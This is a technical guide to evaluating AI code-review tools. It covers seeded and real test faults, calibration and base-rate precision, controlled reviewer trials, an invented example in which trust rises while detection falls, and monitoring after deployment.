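To test a tool that flags lines or judges whole changes, the team can copy sound code from its own repository and put one fault in each copy. One copy might have ">=" in place of ">", and another might lack a permission check. The team can then run the tool on the originals and the faulty copies to measure its detection rate and false alarms. To test a tool that checks descriptions, the team can instead make one claim in a description false, for example by changing "at least" to "greater than".

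Seeded faults are easy to make but may not resemble a model's real mistakes, and Ribeiro and colleagues found that skill at recognising seeded faults did not reliably carry over to independent attempts. The test set should therefore also include real faults from changes that the team later had to repair. Recent faults are best, because the tool's model may have been trained on older public repairs.

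The test set also needs many correct changes. *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on plausible but wrong patches, acknowledges that its 35 correct patches leave wide uncertainty about false alarms. If a tool wrongly rejected 7 of 35 correct patches, its actual false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. Consistency is also hard to establish, since 20 repeated runs could show only that the main model's verdict changed in fewer than about 16% of cases.

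### Calibration and the base rate

The team should also check any confidence score on its own code, using suggestions with known outcomes. It fits any scaling on some of these suggestions and measures calibration and skill on the rest. It should keep at least one project out of the fitting, because the probes that Gros and Devanbu tested did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of code.

Even a score that ranks lines well can produce mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of lines that are faulty, r the share of faulty lines that the tool flags, and f the share of sound lines that it flags. The share of flags that are right is:

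precision = πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

Take an invented flagger that marks 80% of faulty lines and 10% of sound ones. If it only ever gives two scores, flagged or not, its AUC is 0.85. That is better than the 0.78 of the best probe in Gros and Devanbu's combined test on GPT-4o's code. These are the results for 10,000 lines:

| Share of lines that are faulty | Faulty lines flagged | Sound lines flagged | Share of flags that are right |
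|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,600 | 800 | 67% |
| 5% | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| 1% | 80 | 990 | 7% |
| 0.2% | 16 | 998 | 2% |

The AUC is 0.85 in every row because it doesn't depend on how common faults are. But in a 200-line pull request with two faulty lines, the tool would flag about 20 sound lines. If a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the false alarms take ten minutes, and reviewers may soon ignore the flags. For half the flags to be right when 1% of lines are faulty, a tool that catches 80% of faulty lines could flag only 0.8% of sound ones.

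A vendor's figures from a benchmark full of faulty programs are a poor guide to a tool's precision in ordinary review. The team should measure precision on changes with its usual share of faults, and with the number of highlights reviewers will see. Showing only the few highest-scoring lines usually raises precision but misses more faults.

### A trial with reviewers

A tool that passes these checks may still fail to help people. A trial should include at least four conditions:

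| Condition | What reviewers get | What the comparison with the tool shows |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The diff and the tool's output | – |
| Plain diff | The diff and everything reviewers normally use | Whether the tool helps |
| Random highlights | The same number and length of highlights, on randomly chosen changed lines | Whether the position of the highlights matters |
| Extra testing | The plain diff, with extra time to run the code | Whether testing would be a better use of the time |

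If reviewers in a pilot spend three minutes per change on the tool's output, those in the last condition should get three extra minutes for running tests. This comparison is especially relevant to AI-written code, because the practitioners surveyed by Rahman and colleagues reported giving higher priority to running the code themselves when an AI had written it.

A tool that beats random highlights could still be no better than a plain diff, because random highlights can do harm. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), a study of people looking for faults in images, concludes that misplaced highlights may sometimes be worse than none.

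Tools that write explanations need a different control, such as text of the same length that describes the change without assessing it. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) asked language models to judge energy forecasts and gave them written explanations of those forecasts. The explanations did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence. A placebo control indicated that the presence of text caused the increase, whatever its content. People may not react as the language models did, but the result is a good reason to include the control.

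Each reviewer should see a given change only once, and each change should appear equally often in every condition. With four groups of reviewers and four sets of changes, the team can rotate the conditions so that every group works under each condition once. The team should also shuffle the order of the changes. Gao and colleagues, whose own experiment had a faulty shuffle, recommend the Fisher–Yates shuffle, which fills each place in the list with an item chosen at random from those still unplaced, so every order is equally likely.

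The test has to include both sound and faulty changes, and the tool has to be wrong about some of each. Butler and colleagues used one piece of code with four planted bugs. A reviewer might find one of them and miss the rest, so the team should count the faults reviewers find as well as their decisions.

The team should separately record the detection rate, the wrongful rejection rate (the share of sound changes that reviewers reject), review time and trust. Review time runs from when the reviewer opens the change to the final decision, including time spent on the tool. Reviewers should rate their trust more than once, because a single rating can't show how trust changes with experience.

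Reviewers should also name the fault they found, because someone can reject a faulty change for a bad reason. The person who scores these answers should not know which condition they came from. *Scaling Human-AI Coding Collaboration Requires a Governable Consensus Layer* (2026) used blind scoring in a small study, with an answer key fixed in advance. One participant rated the evidence for a change as adequate because it was enough to reject the change, but the researchers meant enough to approve it. Asking directly whether reviewers would accept or reject the change avoids this confusion. A reviewer who misses the planted fault may have found a real one that nobody knew about, so the scorer should allow for that.

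A pilot can show whether people take the task seriously. In a pilot by Gao and colleagues, five participants took from under 5 to over 50 minutes, so the researchers required a written reason for each decision in the main study. Some reviews in the main study still lasted only 11 to 13 seconds. A team should decide in advance how to treat reviews that are too quick to be genuine.

Small trials can detect only large effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of faulty changes that reviewers catch, a team needs about 170 decisions on faulty changes in each condition. It needs more decisions if the same reviewers and changes recur, because those decisions are not independent. A small team could start with the tool and extra testing, and should report the uncertainty along with the result.

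### When trust rises and detection falls

The following invented trial shows why the measures have to stay separate. A tool recommends accepting or rejecting each change and gives reasons. Reviewers make 200 decisions with the tool and 200 with a plain diff, half of them on faulty changes:

| Changes | Decisions in each condition | Rejected with the plain diff | Rejected with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
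| Faulty, and the tool recommends rejection | 40 | 26 | 36 |
| Faulty, but the tool recommends acceptance | 60 | 30 | 8 |
| Sound, and the tool recommends acceptance | 90 | 17 | 4 |
| Sound, but the tool recommends rejection | 10 | 3 | 6 |

The team can calculate agreement even for the plain diff, by comparing reviewers' decisions with advice they never saw:

| Measure | Plain diff | Tool |
|---|---|---|
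| Average trust in the review process, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| Agreement with the tool's advice | 66% | 90% |
| Correct decisions | 68% | 67% |
| Detection rate | 56% | 44% |
| Wrongful rejection rate | 20% | 10% |

The tool helped reviewers with the faults it recognised but led them to accept most of the faults it missed. Reporting only trust and agreement would make the tool look like a success, and reporting only the share of correct decisions would suggest that it made no difference.

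Whether the tool is worth using depends on how common faults are and how much harm they do. If 100 of the team's next 1,000 changes are faulty and the rates stay the same, reviewers using the tool would approve 12 more faulty changes and wrongly reject 90 fewer sound ones. That might be acceptable for a team that writes throwaway scripts, but probably not for one that handles payments. The rates may also change in ordinary work, because reviewers who expect few faults may look less carefully than they did in the trial.

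### Watching the tool in use

Once the tool is in use, the team should store its version and output with each change. If a fault turns up months later, the team can see what the reviewer saw. Editor logs are a poor place for this record because they may not be kept after the merge.

If the team counts only the faults that come to light later, it will overestimate how well reviewers catch faults, because some stay hidden. To get a fairer estimate, the team can ask a second person to review a random sample of accepted changes without the tool. The sample should include changes in which the tool flagged nothing, because reviewers may have checked those less carefully. With the reviewers' consent, the team can also occasionally plant a fault in the review queue, as long as it makes sure that the change containing the fault can't be merged.

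The team has to repeat the checks that don't involve people whenever it switches to a new code model, even if the explanation tool stays the same. Gros and Devanbu compared many probe designs and found that the model that wrote the code accounted for about 60% of the variation in skill, far more than any design choice. One probe had a skill of 0.19 on lines by GPT-4o and 0.31 on lines by the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder, which made more mistakes. A better code model may also leave fewer faulty lines, so a larger share of the same flagger's warnings could be false alarms. If the new figures miss the target set at the start, the team should repeat the trial or switch the tool off.
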